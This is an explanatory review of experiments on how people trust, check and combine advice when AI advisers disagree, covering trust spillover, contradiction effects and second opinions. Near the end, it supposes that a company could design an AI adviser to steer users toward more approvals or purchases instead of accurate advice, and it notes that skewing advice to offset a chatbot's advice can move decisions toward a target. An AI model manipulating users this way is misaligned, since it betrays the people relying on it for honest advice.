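On personal and moral questions, an adviser can agree with someone's values but disagree with the decision those values lead to. The November 2026 study *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* separated agreement on values from agreement on decisions. It gave 121 people in the US and UK a questionnaire about their values, then used the answers to work out which option each person's values favoured in eight everyday dilemmas.

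One dilemma was whether to attend a close friend's birthday party or stay at home and prepare for a work presentation. A participant who valued caring for others above achievement saw three replies:

- Go to the party, because being there shows that you care.
- Go to the party, because it shows competence and strengthens your reputation.
- Stay at home, because caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself.

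Participants then chose which adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision. In 40% of cases, they picked the adviser that shared their values but recommended the option they didn't favour. They picked the adviser that matched both their values and their favoured option in 31% of cases, and the one that matched only their favoured option in 29%.

The researchers suggest that people may want alternatives grounded in their own values, which is plausible, but the study's design allows another explanation. Two of the three advisers always recommended the favoured option, so people who wanted to hear that recommendation would have split their choices between them. Together, those two advisers received 60% of choices, which is compatible with a mild preference for agreement. The two may also have looked alike. Other people rated how different the reasons behind the same recommendation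 were, giving an average of 3.02 out of 5. Participants also did not say what they themselves would do, so the adviser that recommended the "other" option may sometimes have agreed with them.

Participants then considered using the same advisers for new tasks and showed no clear preference among them. They rejected all three in 12% of cases when the adviser would only give advice, 27% when it would draft a message and 38% when it would act for them. People with a stronger preference for one value over another were more likely to refuse advice or drafting. In the drafting task, the refusal rate was 16% in the third of participants with the weakest preferences and 41% in the third with the strongest.

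The study can't show whether disagreement caused these refusals, because it had no comparison group whose advisers agreed. The dilemmas also had no right answers, so the choices can't show whether any adviser deserved more trust. But participants had good reason to be cautious about letting an adviser act, since they had not seen how it would handle the new situation.

### Blaming one adviser or all of them

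When people know which system has failed, they still have to decide whether to trust the others less. With component-specific trust, they judge each system separately and lose trust only in the faulty one, whereas with system-wide trust, they lose trust in the others too.

In the early 1990s, Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant where one of three automated subsystems sometimes failed. People's trust in that subsystem could change without affecting their trust in the other two (reviewed in Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022, *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*).

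Most later experiments found system-wide trust. People who monitored aircraft gauges with several automated aids lost the most trust in the faulty aid, but they also lost some trust in the reliable ones. The same happened with drones, even when each drone had its own colour, size and wing shape. Telling people how well each component was performing reduced the spillover but did not remove it. This unnecessary distrust can slow responses, worsen performance and make people check reliable aids more often. Experience may partly explain the different results, since Lee and Moray's participants worked over several days, while people in most later studies had about an hour or less.

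Lopez and colleagues tested whether giving each part of a system a distinct voice would help people judge the parts separately. In their simulated smart home, 82 students could adjust the lights in four rooms themselves or leave the job to a voice assistant. Half had one assistant for the whole house, and half had a different assistant, with its own name and voice, for each room. All the rooms' systems worked perfectly for the first 12 rounds. During the next 48, the living-room system succeeded 60% of the time, and the assistant announced each failure. Students rated their trust in each room's system from 0 to 100 after each stage.

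| Room | One voice: before | One voice: after | Four voices: before | Four voices: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room (became unreliable) | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Bedroom | 45 | 68 | 46 | 42 |
| Kitchen | 46 | 65 | 45 | 43 |
| Dining room | 46 | 63 | 44 | 41 |

With four voices, trust fell reliably only for the living room. With one voice, it fell for the living room and rose for the other rooms. Lopez and colleagues interpret the rise as a form of system-wide trust, because one component's failure changed opinions of the others. Unlike in the gauge and drone experiments, however, the failure did not reduce trust in the reliable components. The other rooms worked perfectly throughout, so the students with one voice gave more accurate ratings. The number of voices made no detectable difference to how often students used each room's system, so this may be another case in which reliance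 does not match trust, as when people follow an assistant they rate as unreliable.

Experiments on AI more generally find that distrust of one system spreads to others. In 13 studies of failures in public services, with 3,724 participants, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023, *Algorithmic Transference*) found that people generalised an AI's failure to other AI systems more than they generalised a human's failure to other people. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* reports the same difference in four experiments and links it to a belief that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its errors. Distrust can also spread to systems that do a different job. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people used several algorithms for different prediction tasks. When one performed poorly, they became less willing to use the others.

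Misconduct has a similar effect on moral judgements. In *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024), participants read about a chatbot that deliberately downloaded malicious software at work or one that did its job. On a scale from 1 to 7, the misconduct raised ratings of how likely the chatbot was to act immorally from 2.63 to 4.53, and ratings of chatbots in general from 2.74 to 3.93. Giving the AI a name did not prevent this spillover. In a second experiment, misconduct by an AI lowered people's moral opinion of all AIs, but misconduct by a human with the same name did not affect their opinion of all humans. The researchers suggest that people see AIs as more alike than humans. These ratings concern morality, and people can think a chatbot immoral without doubting its answers.

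### Chatbots from different companies

None of these experiments tested disagreement between chatbots from different companies. Such chatbots have different names, makers and apps, which should make it easier to judge them separately, as it was for the students with four voices. But neither visible differences between drones nor giving an AI a name stopped distrust from spreading. The chatbot that was wrong would probably lose the most trust, with the others losing some.

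A more important difference is that these experiments usually made it clear which system had failed. A disagreement between two chatbots doesn't show which one is wrong, so blaming one is reasonable only if there is evidence against it, such as a worse record or a source that doesn't support its claim.

If the user later learns that one chatbot was wrong on a yes-or-no question, they also learn that the other was right. Their trust in the second chatbot should then recover, and they may have reason to trust it more than before. Something similar may have happened with the single voice, when the reliable rooms gained trust after the living room began to fail. Lopez and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people also trusted a reliable system more after researchers paired it with an unreliable one.

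But if a user discovers a chatbot's error without having asked another, some loss of trust in other chatbots is warranted, because chatbots share many of their errors. If two chatbots are both 95% accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second is wrong on about half of the yes-or-no questions that the first gets wrong. The user should be much more suspicious of the second chatbot's answer to that question, and somewhat more suspicious of its answers to similar ones. The error is a poor reason to distrust it on unrelated subjects.

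People seem able to make at least part of this distinction with a single AI. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), participants saw an AI give confident wrong answers to either trivia or mathematics questions. Afterwards, their trust in the AI differed between the kind of question it had got wrong and the other kind, so they did not treat the errors as equally relevant to both.

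## Whether disagreement makes people check more carefully

Someone who trusts two chatbots less after seeing them disagree still has to decide which answer to use. Checking is most worthwhile at this point, because a contradicted answer is far more likely than usual to be wrong. In experiments, people who see a contradiction often accept fewer wrong answers, but there is much less evidence that they look anything up.

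### From noticing a conflict to settling it

For a conflict between AI advisers to improve a decision, the person first has to notice that two statements can't both be true. They then have to look for the cause, perhaps by rereading the answers or opening a source, and find evidence that shows which answer is right.

In June 2024, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025). One participant had to work out whether Tesla launched its first car before or after Dropbox was founded. ChatGPT first said the car launched in 2008, then changed the year to 2006. The participant noticed the change, asked about individual facts in three more rounds of messages, and reached the right answer.

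Many checks don't settle the disagreement. Suppose two equally accurate advisers disagree on a yes-or-no question. If a user checks a share c of such conflicts, settles a share s of the ones they check, and otherwise picks at random, they are right ½ + cs/2 of the time. A user who checks every conflict but settles only 40% of them is right 70% of the time, the same as a user who checks only 40% and settles them all. Urging the first user to check more wouldn't help, because they already check every conflict and need better sources or more knowledge.

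Asking the same chatbot again rarely seems to change people's answers. Kim and colleagues had participants repeat their tasks with follow-up prompts, such as a request to explain why the answer might be wrong. Participants gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases, yet their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. Checking sources was more useful. Across both attempts, participants answered correctly 11 times after ChatGPT gave a wrong answer, and they had checked sources in 7 of those cases. In another 4 cases, they checked sources and still agreed with the wrong answer.

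Even a careful search can fail on technical subjects. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) mentions a participant who reported carefully verifying medical answers on the web and feeling very confident in the results. The participant got 50% of the questions right, no better than guessing between the two options.

People who lack the time, knowledge or sources to work out which AI adviser is right may not try. One reader of contradictory AI passages concluded, "You can't trust it to give you a real answer." Others may pick an answer at random, in which case consulting a second adviser takes time without helping them.

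They may also follow the answer that sounds better. Some readers of contradictory passages chose the one that seemed more "fluent" or "more logical", but two modern chatbots can both be fluent when one is wrong. A fuller explanation doesn't reliably indicate a correct answer either. In a larger experiment by Kim and colleagues, adding an explanation to an answer without sources raised agreement from 67% to 78% when the answer was right, and from 78% to 83% when it was wrong.

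### What research on automation suggests

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. Participants did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The system's reliability stayed high or low throughout for some participants and alternated between the two every ten minutes for others.

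After about 20 minutes, people using systems with constant reliability were much worse at catching failures than people using systems whose reliability varied. When monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability varied. Complacency therefore seems to depend on having other tasks, which most people who consult a chatbot at work probably have.

Later work suggests that the level of reliability also matters. According to a research summary in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019), complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems, especially when nobody explains their behaviour, and it affects experts as well as novices. In one experiment from that summary, people detected more failures when automation was less reliable, but still did worse than people working manually. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*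 (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) adds that operators accept more advice from automation they judge to be reliable.

If disagreement lowers a user's estimate of the advisers' reliability, it could make them more careful. But trust doesn't always follow changes in reliability. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025), participants got immediate feedback on their own performance while the automation's reliability changed. They did better when the automation was more reliable, but their trust fell over time whether reliability was rising or falling.

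In the simulator, participants had to spot failures that the automation had missed, whereas a disagreement between chatbots is itself a warning. Complacency is probably a greater danger when the chatbots agree, because accurate chatbots agree for long stretches and nothing prompts users to check for errors both chatbots make.

### Reading contradictory passages

In 2024, researchers tested directly whether contradictory answers make people read more carefully. They asked 252 people in the US and UK which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then showed each person one, two or three passages answering the question. The researchers had edited these passages, originally written by GPT-3.5, so that some correctly named the United Kingdom and others wrongly named Germany. Readers believed that a single AI assistant had written all the passages, and they weren't allowed to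 search for information.

Afterwards, readers rated the AI's capacity and answered three comprehension questions. They had to identify the country, a supporting detail that fitted the country in the passage, and a detail that was the same in every passage.

Contradictions lowered the rating by an estimated 0.18 standard deviations with two passages and 0.13 with three. They raised comprehension by 0.11 standard deviations with two passages but had no reliable effect with three. One reader of a contradictory pair said the different answers "made me think more about what the text was saying."

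The comprehension result is less certain than the ratings. Average scores were similar whether or not the passages contradicted each other, and the gain appeared only after the researchers adjusted for other factors, including how many of the passages were correct. That adjustment is difficult with two passages, because every contradictory pair contained exactly one correct passage and every consistent pair contained two or none. The experiment therefore can't cleanly separate the effect of a contradiction from that of seeing exactly one correct passage.

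Contradictions improved answers about the country and the detail that went with it, but not about the detail that did not vary. If people had read everything more closely, those answers should have improved too, unless the question was too easy to show an improvement. People may have concentrated on the points where the passages differed.

When given three passages, many readers seem to have counted how many supported each answer instead of comparing the arguments. One reader was confident because "Germany came out twice out of the three passages." The researchers suspect that the extra reading also led people to skim.

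People's answers before and after reading support this explanation. When three unanimous passages contradicted a reader's first answer, 19 of 21 readers switched. When the passages split 2 to 1 against the reader, 38 of 54 switched, so a split made people more willing to keep their own answer. But they followed the majority about as often when it was right (27 of 38, or 71%) as when it was wrong (11 of 16, or 69%). These groups are small, but there is no sign that readers kept their answers more often because they had worked out who was right.

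The researchers then resampled the responses to estimate comprehension with AI assistants that were 50% to 98% accurate. Reading two passages produced better comprehension than reading one at every accuracy level, and the advantage grew with accuracy. Contradictions can't explain that growth, because they become rarer as accuracy rises. Reading the same correct information twice might help, or the pattern could be chance, since the simulation reused data from groups of only 18 people. The researchers recommend showing two answers from weaker models but only one from models that are more than 90% accurate, to avoid exposing people to errors unnecessarily.

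### Contradictions within one explanation

People also accept fewer wrong answers when an explanation contradicts itself. In August 2024, Kim and colleagues gave 308 people eight factual questions each, along with responses from a fictional AI called Theta. The responses came from ChatGPT and Perplexity, and the researchers arranged for half the answers to be wrong. They chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly.

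Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contain a contradiction. One of these answers was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the explanation put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half.

| Explanation given with a wrong answer | Agreed with the wrong answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
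| Consistent | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Contradictory | 69.7% | 30.3% |

People agreed with wrong answers about 73% of the time when the answers came with no explanation, so a contradiction roughly cancelled the extra persuasion that an explanation provided. An earlier, much smaller study by Si and colleagues, which Kim and colleagues cite, also found that inconsistent explanations could reduce over-reliance.

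People did not spend reliably more time on contradictory responses or open more sources, so those who rejected the answers probably relied on what was already on the page. In the Brazil example, anyone who compared the two numbers could find both the error and the right answer. Still, about seven in ten people accepted answers that conflicted with the explanations given with them.

The contradictions arose by accident in three questions, and readers may have found those answers less believable for other reasons. None of the explanations for correct answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether people would also have rejected correct answers for being badly explained.

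Theta was right 50% of the time, far less often than today's chatbots are on most factual questions. But when two equally accurate advisers disagree on a yes-or-no question, each also has a 50% chance of being right. The comparison is imperfect because participants saw one answer at a time and did not know how often Theta was wrong.

In the same experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, even though sources were one click away. When people opened a source, they spent an average of 2.11 minutes on the question and answered correctly 60% of the time, compared with 1.08 minutes and 49% when they didn't. That is roughly one more correct answer for every nine extra minutes. But people chose whether to open sources, so some of the difference may be because more careful people opened them more often.

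When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one source were right only 37% of the time, even though the sources were generally accurate and relevant. Some may have opened a page without finding the important passage, and others may have trusted Theta's summary over what they read.

Conflicts between Theta's answer and its sources may have slowed people down. When responses had no explanation, adding sources increased the average time by about 11 seconds if the answer was right and 30 seconds if it was wrong. People opened sources about 28% of the time in both cases, so more frequent clicking doesn't explain the longer delay. Kim and colleagues suggest that people spent the extra time resolving the conflict. 45 participants wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when the sources contradicted it.

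### When a warning replaces checking

A warning about uncertainty can also reduce checking if people rely on it instead of looking elsewhere. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Half the answers were correct. Participants could open links in the response or use a search panel beside it, and the software recorded both.

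One group saw only the answers. A second group also saw a single uncertainty score for each answer, and a third saw uncertain words highlighted in red. A fourth saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with an uncertainty score. The diagram resembles a disagreement between advisers because it puts reasons to doubt an answer next to reasons to believe it.

| | Answer alone | Diagram of arguments |
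|---|---|---|
| Opened a link | 55.7% | 31.8% |
| Searched the web | 34.2% | 24.7% |
| Said they had relied on the AI | 67.5% | 74.3% |
| Answered correctly | 65.7% | 64.6% |

The figures are estimated averages across questions. People who saw the diagram were less confident in their own answers but checked less. One participant explained that the AI tool had seemed "to summarize all key information". The same model produced both the claim and the arguments against it, so people may have felt they had already considered both sides without getting any independent evidence.

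The diagram reduced web searches, but it may mostly have discouraged ones that weren't needed. People who saw the diagram searched on 16% of questions when the AI was right and 34% when it was wrong, and the 34% is almost the same as the overall rate for people who saw the answer alone. Accuracy did not improve, however.

The other displays had different effects, so how a designer presents a conflict may matter as much as whether users see it. Highlighting uncertain words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73% without significantly changing link clicks or web searches. A single score made people less confident in their own answers but did not significantly change how often they checked or agreed. No display reliably changed accuracy or the time people took.

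### What researchers have measured when AI systems conflict

Self-reports of vigilance can be misleading. Someone who says a contradiction made them think harder may only have hesitated briefly before choosing the more fluent answer. In the contradictory-passages experiment, the researchers measured comprehension but relied on people's own accounts of reading more carefully. They did not use reading time as an outcome, so they can't show that people spent longer on the contradictory passages. In the medical experiment, by contrast, people who reported relying more on the AI also opened fewer links.

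Evidence from separate advisers covers only some measures of checking. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, found that people took longer to decide when a second opinion from another person often contradicted an AI. When the researchers attributed such opinions to another AI, people accepted wrong advice less often but also rejected correct advice more often. Rejecting more wrong advice is weak evidence of vigilance, because people who simply become more sceptical will reject some wrong advice without checking it.

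Tsuchiya and Baba found that people reported less confidence in their decisions after the AI advisers disagreed, but a less confident person may or may not check. Both experiments showed the material for each decision on the screen, as a film review or a short personal profile, so they did not test whether disagreement leads people to open outside sources. The figures above for links and web searches all come from people using one AI system at a time.

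Those figures may not apply when two chatbots disagree. A reader of the Brazil explanation could find the mistake by comparing two numbers, but if two chatbots give different dates for the same event, their answers may not contain a similar clue. The user has a stronger reason to open a source, but will still have to guess if that takes too long or the source is hard to understand.

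## Decisions made with two AI opinions

When a second AI contradicts the first, people become less willing to follow the first. That prevents some mistakes but causes others, because the second AI sometimes contradicts a right answer. In experiments so far, the two effects have roughly cancelled out. Over-reliance has fallen, but decisions have not clearly become more accurate.

### Why both kinds of error change at once

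Suppose a person follows an adviser that is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions, then starts seeing a second adviser that is equally accurate and makes independent errors. The two disagree on 42 of every 100 questions, and the first adviser is wrong in 21 of those disagreements. If the person can't tell which adviser is right and switches to the second in half of the disagreements, they correct 10.5 mistakes and introduce 10.5 new ones on average.

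Accuracy stays at 70%, but both measures of reliance change. Over-reliance falls from 100% to 65%, because the person now rejects 10.5 of the 30 wrong answers. Under-reliance rises from 0% to 15%, because they also reject 10.5 of the 70 right ones. The fall is larger than the rise only because there are fewer wrong answers than right ones. A researcher could truthfully report that over-reliance fell by 35 points and under-reliance rose by only 15, even though the person's decisions were no more accurate.

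With two equally accurate advisers, people gain from a second opinion only if they are more likely to abandon the first adviser when it is wrong than when it is right. If they abandon it in a share w of the disagreements where it is wrong and a share v of those where it is right, accuracy changes by D(w − v)/2, where D is the rate of disagreement. If w is 60% and v is 40%, the gain is 4.2 percentage points for the two advisers above. The gain is only about half a point for two advisers that are each 95% accurate and have an error correlation of 0.5, because they disagree on fewer than 5% of questions.

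If the second adviser is less accurate than the first, it is wrong more than half the time when the two disagree, and people need to be better at spotting those mistakes just to decide as well as they would with the first adviser alone.

### A second opinion on every decision

Lu and colleagues tested second opinions in three preregistered experiments. Online workers in the US judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. They all saw the verdict of an AI based on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. The AI was right on 15 of the 20 reviews. Some participants also saw a second verdict from workers who had judged the same reviews earlier without seeing the AI's answer.

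The first experiment had 428 participants. A control group saw only the AI's verdict, and three other groups also saw second opinions from workers who had agreed with the AI often, about half the time or rarely.

| | Often agreed | Agreed half the time | Rarely agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 77% | 50% | 30% |
| Contradicted the AI when it was right | 18% | 49% | 69% |
| Contradicted the AI when it was wrong | 40% | 53% | 73% |
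| Accuracy of the second opinions | 72% | 52% | 42% |
| Fall in over-reliance (d) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Rise in under-reliance (d) | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.22 |

The accuracy figures follow from the agreement rates. The last two rows show Cohen's d, which is the difference from the control group divided by the standard deviation. Researchers usually call a value of 0.2 small.

More frequent contradiction led to larger drops in over-reliance but also larger rises in under-reliance. No group's accuracy differed significantly from the control group's. With the workers who often agreed, over-reliance fell by 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by 6. Because the AI was right on three-quarters of the reviews, those changes imply a loss of about 1.6 points of accuracy, which is too small for the experiment to distinguish from chance.

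The opinions that reduced over-reliance most were also the least accurate. They came from workers who rarely agreed with the AI and were right only 42% of the time, less often than if they had guessed. Over 20 reviews, these workers contradicted about ten of the AI's right answers and fewer than four of its wrong ones. An ideal user would have ignored these opinions or even done the opposite.

People didn't distinguish well between justified and mistaken contradictions of the AI. Lu and colleagues' statistical model implies that, for a typical review, a contradiction from a worker who usually agreed lowered the chance of following the AI from 87% to 67% when the AI was right, and from 79% to 55% when it was wrong. The two falls, of 20 and 24 points, are similar, so people seem to have treated the contradiction mainly as a reason to doubt the AI.

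When the second opinion agreed with the AI, people followed the AI no more often than the control group did, and less often when the AI was wrong. Seeing a second opinion may therefore make people somewhat more sceptical, whatever that opinion is.

Frequent contradiction slowed people only slightly (d = 0.17 with workers who agreed half the time and 0.15 with those who rarely agreed), and the researchers found no reliable delay with workers who often agreed. The extra time is weak evidence of careful thought. Participants spent an average of five to eight seconds on each decision, and the reviews were 280 to 300 words long, so they can't have read most of them in full. People who only skimmed would have had little basis for telling which verdict was right. A professional making an important decision might do better.

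### When the second opinion comes from "another AI"

The second experiment, with 516 participants, tested whether the source of the opinion matters. Lu and colleagues reused the verdicts of the workers who had often or rarely agreed with the AI. They told some participants that the verdicts came from another worker and others that the verdicts came from a different AI.

Labelling the second opinion as coming from "another AI" or "another worker" made no significant difference to over-reliance, under-reliance or accuracy. All four groups with second opinions rejected correct advice more often than the control group. All but the group that saw frequent agreement from "another AI" also accepted wrong advice less often. That group and the group that saw frequent contradiction from "another worker" were significantly less accurate than the control group. The reason these two groups in particular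 did worse is unclear, so this result is better evidence against an accuracy gain than for any specific harm.

The differences may also be less certain than they appear. The main tests treated each person's 20 decisions as independent observations, which tends to overstate statistical significance.

The experiment shows how people react to the label "another AI", but not how they react to two real AI systems, whose mistakes may follow a different pattern. The workers who often agreed with the AI are the closest substitute for a second AI. Their errors had a correlation of about 0.41 with the AI's, similar to the 0.38 to 0.46 that Chen measured between language models. But both sources were much less accurate than today's leading models, so participants saw far more conflicts than a user of two current chatbots would on most questions.

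### Letting people ask for a second opinion

Lu and colleagues suspected that second opinions failed to improve accuracy because so many of them contradicted right answers. If people can sometimes tell when the AI is wrong, they could avoid many of those contradictions by asking for a second opinion only when they doubt the AI. In the third experiment, 336 people judged the same reviews. Two groups could click a button to see the verdict of another worker, who often agreed with the AI in one group and rarely did in the other.

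Across everyone in those two groups, the button increased under-reliance (d = 0.12 and 0.16) but did not significantly reduce over-reliance or change accuracy. People also didn't take longer to decide. However, about two-thirds of the people with a button never used it and so never saw a second opinion.

The researchers then looked only at people who had asked for a second opinion at least once. They matched each of the 31 such people in the group whose second opinions often agreed with the AI to a control-group member of similar age, gender, education, programming knowledge and performance on a short reasoning test. The 31 accepted 47% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 61% for their matches, and did not reject significantly more of its right answers. They were right on 73% of reviews and their matches on 69%, a difference that could be due to chance.

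Among the 44 people who asked for opinions from workers who rarely agreed, over-reliance fell and under-reliance rose, as in the earlier experiments. A second opinion seems to help only if it is reasonably accurate, even when people ask for it.

The result for the 31 people is promising, but self-selection probably explains part of it. People who choose to ask may be more careful or more sceptical than those who don't, and matching on age or education doesn't remove such differences. The people who asked also had less education and less programming knowledge, on average, than those who never asked.

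These people also saw few contradictions, which suggests that the second opinions weren't the only cause. They asked for a second opinion on 51% of the reviews that the AI got wrong, and the workers contradicted about 40% of its wrong answers. If the opinions they requested were typical, they saw a contradiction on about a fifth of the AI's mistakes. For the second opinions alone to lower over-reliance by 14 points, roughly 70% of those contradictions would have had to change a decision. But in the first experiment, a contradiction lowered the chance of following a wrong AI by only about 24 points.

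People in the same group asked on 47% of the reviews the AI got right, almost as often as on those it got wrong, so they weren't asking at especially useful moments either.

A forecasting experiment suggests that seeking a second AI opinion is partly a personal habit. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) had 69 people make forecasts with advice from a company's AI. In some rounds, they could also see a personal AI's forecast if they typed a code within a time limit. In the two rounds with the shortest code, 28 people never obtained the second forecast, 12 obtained it once and 29 obtained it both times. If everyone had been equally likely to obtain it in each round, the split would have been about 17, 34 and 18.

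Over the ten rounds that required a code, 20 people never obtained the personal AI's forecast and 3 always did. Participants obtained it in 51% of rounds with four-character codes but only 25% with ten-character codes. Much of that drop came from failed attempts, since people tried in 54% of rounds with the shorter codes and still tried in 42% with the longer ones. The longer codes also came later in the game, when participants may have been tired.

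Offering second opinions only on request avoids giving everyone unnecessary contradictions, but some people will miss useful ones because they don't ask. Researchers could let everyone ask and grant a random half of the requests, which would separate the effect of the opinion from differences between people who ask and people who don't.

### Adding reasons to the disagreement

The second opinions on film reviews were verdicts without explanations, so participants could compare them only with their own reading of the review. Alternative answers without much support seem to help mainly when the AI is right. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), researchers showed people a model's two most likely answers to 122 questions on which it had low confidence. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had answered correctly, but by a statistically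 non-significant 5.3 points on those it had answered incorrectly.

Seeing the reasons behind conflicting answers could help people choose better between them. Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) tested this in *Dissenting Explanations* by asking 178 people to judge whether 20 reviews of Chicago hotels were genuine or fake. Everyone saw the verdict of a simple statistical model, and most also saw highlighted words that supported it. One group then saw another model's opposite verdict and the words that supported it.

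These dissenting explanations significantly reduced over-reliance compared with a single explanation, and the group that saw them had the lowest average trust in the AI's suggestions. Accuracy did not differ significantly between groups.

The results are consistent with people merely having become more reluctant to follow the first model. Reingold and colleagues argue that this would have lowered accuracy, but the model was right on only 12 of the 20 reviews, so people could have rejected equal numbers of additional right and wrong answers without any change in accuracy. People who saw the dissenting explanations agreed with the first model about as often as a separate group that judged the reviews without AI and was right 61% of the time.

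The dissent therefore seems to have cancelled the first model's influence and left people relying on their own judgement. One participant reported briefly consulting the AI, then going "with my own determination". This did not hurt their accuracy on these reviews, because the model and unaided people were almost equally accurate. But the first model was right on 87% of the full set of reviews, so ignoring it in general would be a serious mistake.

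The choice of reviews limits what the experiment can show. The two models disagreed on only 10% of the available reviews, and all 20 used in the experiment came from that group. Participants in the dissent condition saw a conflict every time, so the conflict couldn't help them tell easy reviews from hard ones.

People who saw only the first model's verdict, with the words for and against it highlighted, accepted significantly more wrong answers than those who saw the second model's opposing verdict and highlighted words. The opposing verdict may explain the difference. No group saw it without highlighted words, so it is unclear how much those words added to the effect of the disagreement itself.

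### Arguments for both answers

Highlighted words are a weak form of argument, and a language model can make a fuller case for each side. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four difficult two-choice questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. People first gave their own answer, then discussed the question with GPT-3.5, a long-obsolete chatbot. Half read a model's arguments for each answer before the discussion.

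The researchers chose each person's four questions so that the AI's direct answer was right on exactly three. They told participants that it was right most of the time but not always.

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People before any help | 55% |
| People after talking to the AI | 69% |
| People who also read both arguments | 73% |
| The AI's direct answers | 75% |

The difference between 69% and 73% was not statistically significant. People who read both arguments did significantly better on the questions the AI got wrong, but the researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs confirmation.

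The arguments seem to have reduced the AI's influence on people whether it was right or wrong. The odds that people assigned to the AI's answer rose about threefold after the conversation if they had read the arguments, and about fivefold if they had not. The researchers had expected the arguments to help people distinguish the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, but they found no significant evidence of this. People who read both arguments also gave less accurate probabilities for their final answers, even though slightly more of those answers were right.

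Participants answered correctly in 72 of the 192 conversations where the AI's direct answer was wrong. In 40 of those 72, they got the AI to contradict itself, combined its answers to different questions, or both. In another 20, the AI supported the right answer during the conversation. Some people can therefore use a contradiction they uncover themselves, though prepared arguments for both sides did not reliably produce the same benefit.

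In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted incomes and reoffending with an AI's recommendation. Adding a language model's written analysis of the case did not significantly change their accuracy or their reliance on the recommendation, whether the analysis appeared all at once or in stages.

People may do better when they can check arguments against outside sources, but help from the model they are checking isn't necessarily enough. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment in which 106 freelancers researched a model's answers online. Half also received questions from that model to guide their research. The guidance gave no overall advantage, and both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. The researchers note that they tested only simple methods, so a longer debate between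 models could still help.

### Combining a company's AI with a personal one

When advisers give numbers, people can compromise between them, which yes-or-no questions don't allow. In Liu and Sinchaisri's game, participants acted as city managers and forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a grant programme. They made an initial forecast, saw advice, then made a final forecast. The researchers had written all the advice beforehand and labelled it as coming from the company's AI, a personal AI or a human expert.

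When both AI forecasts appeared automatically, people's final forecasts were best described as a weighted average of their own first forecast (0.35), the company AI's forecast (0.37) and the personal AI's forecast (0.28). When only the company AI's forecast appeared, its weight was 0.65 and the weight on the person's own forecast was again 0.35. Adding the personal AI therefore seems to have reduced the weight people gave the company's AI without changing the weight they gave their own forecasts.

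That comparison is uncertain because each arrangement covered only two rounds, and the rounds involved different tasks. The estimated weight on the company's AI alone was higher than the 0.55 on the personal AI alone, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.42 to 0.79. Another measure of influence reversed the order, so the experiment doesn't show that people favour a company's AI.

Averaging helps when the advisers' forecasts fall on opposite sides of the true value. Suppose the true value is 500, the company's AI forecasts 400, the personal AI forecasts 600 and the person's first guess is 450. The two AI forecasts average 500. But someone who uses the weights above would answer 0.35 × 450 + 0.37 × 400 + 0.28 × 600, or about 474. The error comes partly from their own guess and partly from weighting the two advisers unequally.

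If both advisers' forecasts are too high, their average will be too high as well. This matters for users of real chatbots because the forecasting errors of leading models are strongly correlated. When both advisers err in the same direction, the person's own forecast may be the only one that moves the answer in the right direction, so it is sensible to keep some weight on it.

Liu and Sinchaisri also studied what happens when one adviser changes its recommendation to offset the other's error. In some rounds, they set the company's forecast as far from the truth as the personal AI's, but on the opposite side. Participants' average error was 24.9 in those rounds, compared with 30.3 when they left the company's forecast unadjusted. The difference is too uncertain to show a benefit, and a real company couldn't copy this method exactly because it wouldn't know the true number.

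A company could still move its advice away from what it expects a popular chatbot to recommend. Liu and Sinchaisri show mathematically that this is an adviser's best strategy for bringing the final decision close to a target. It works less well when only some users consult the chatbot, because advice adjusted for them will mislead everyone else. With the weights from the experiment, the remaining error is largest when about 58% of users consult the chatbot.

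A company might design an AI adviser to get employees to approve more applications or customers to buy more, rather than to give accurate advice. If that adviser disagrees with a chatbot, the user can't assume that both opinions are best estimates. The size of the disagreement may partly reflect how far the company wants to push the decision.

### Showing disagreement inside one system's advice

A designer can also show a conflict between parts of a single system. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars judged whether the asking prices in listings from June 2026 were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 assessed each car three times, once from its photographs, once from its specifications and once from both. Everyone saw the overall verdict. Depending on their group, they also saw the separate verdicts, written explanations, both or neither.

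| What people saw | Followed correct advice | Rejected wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
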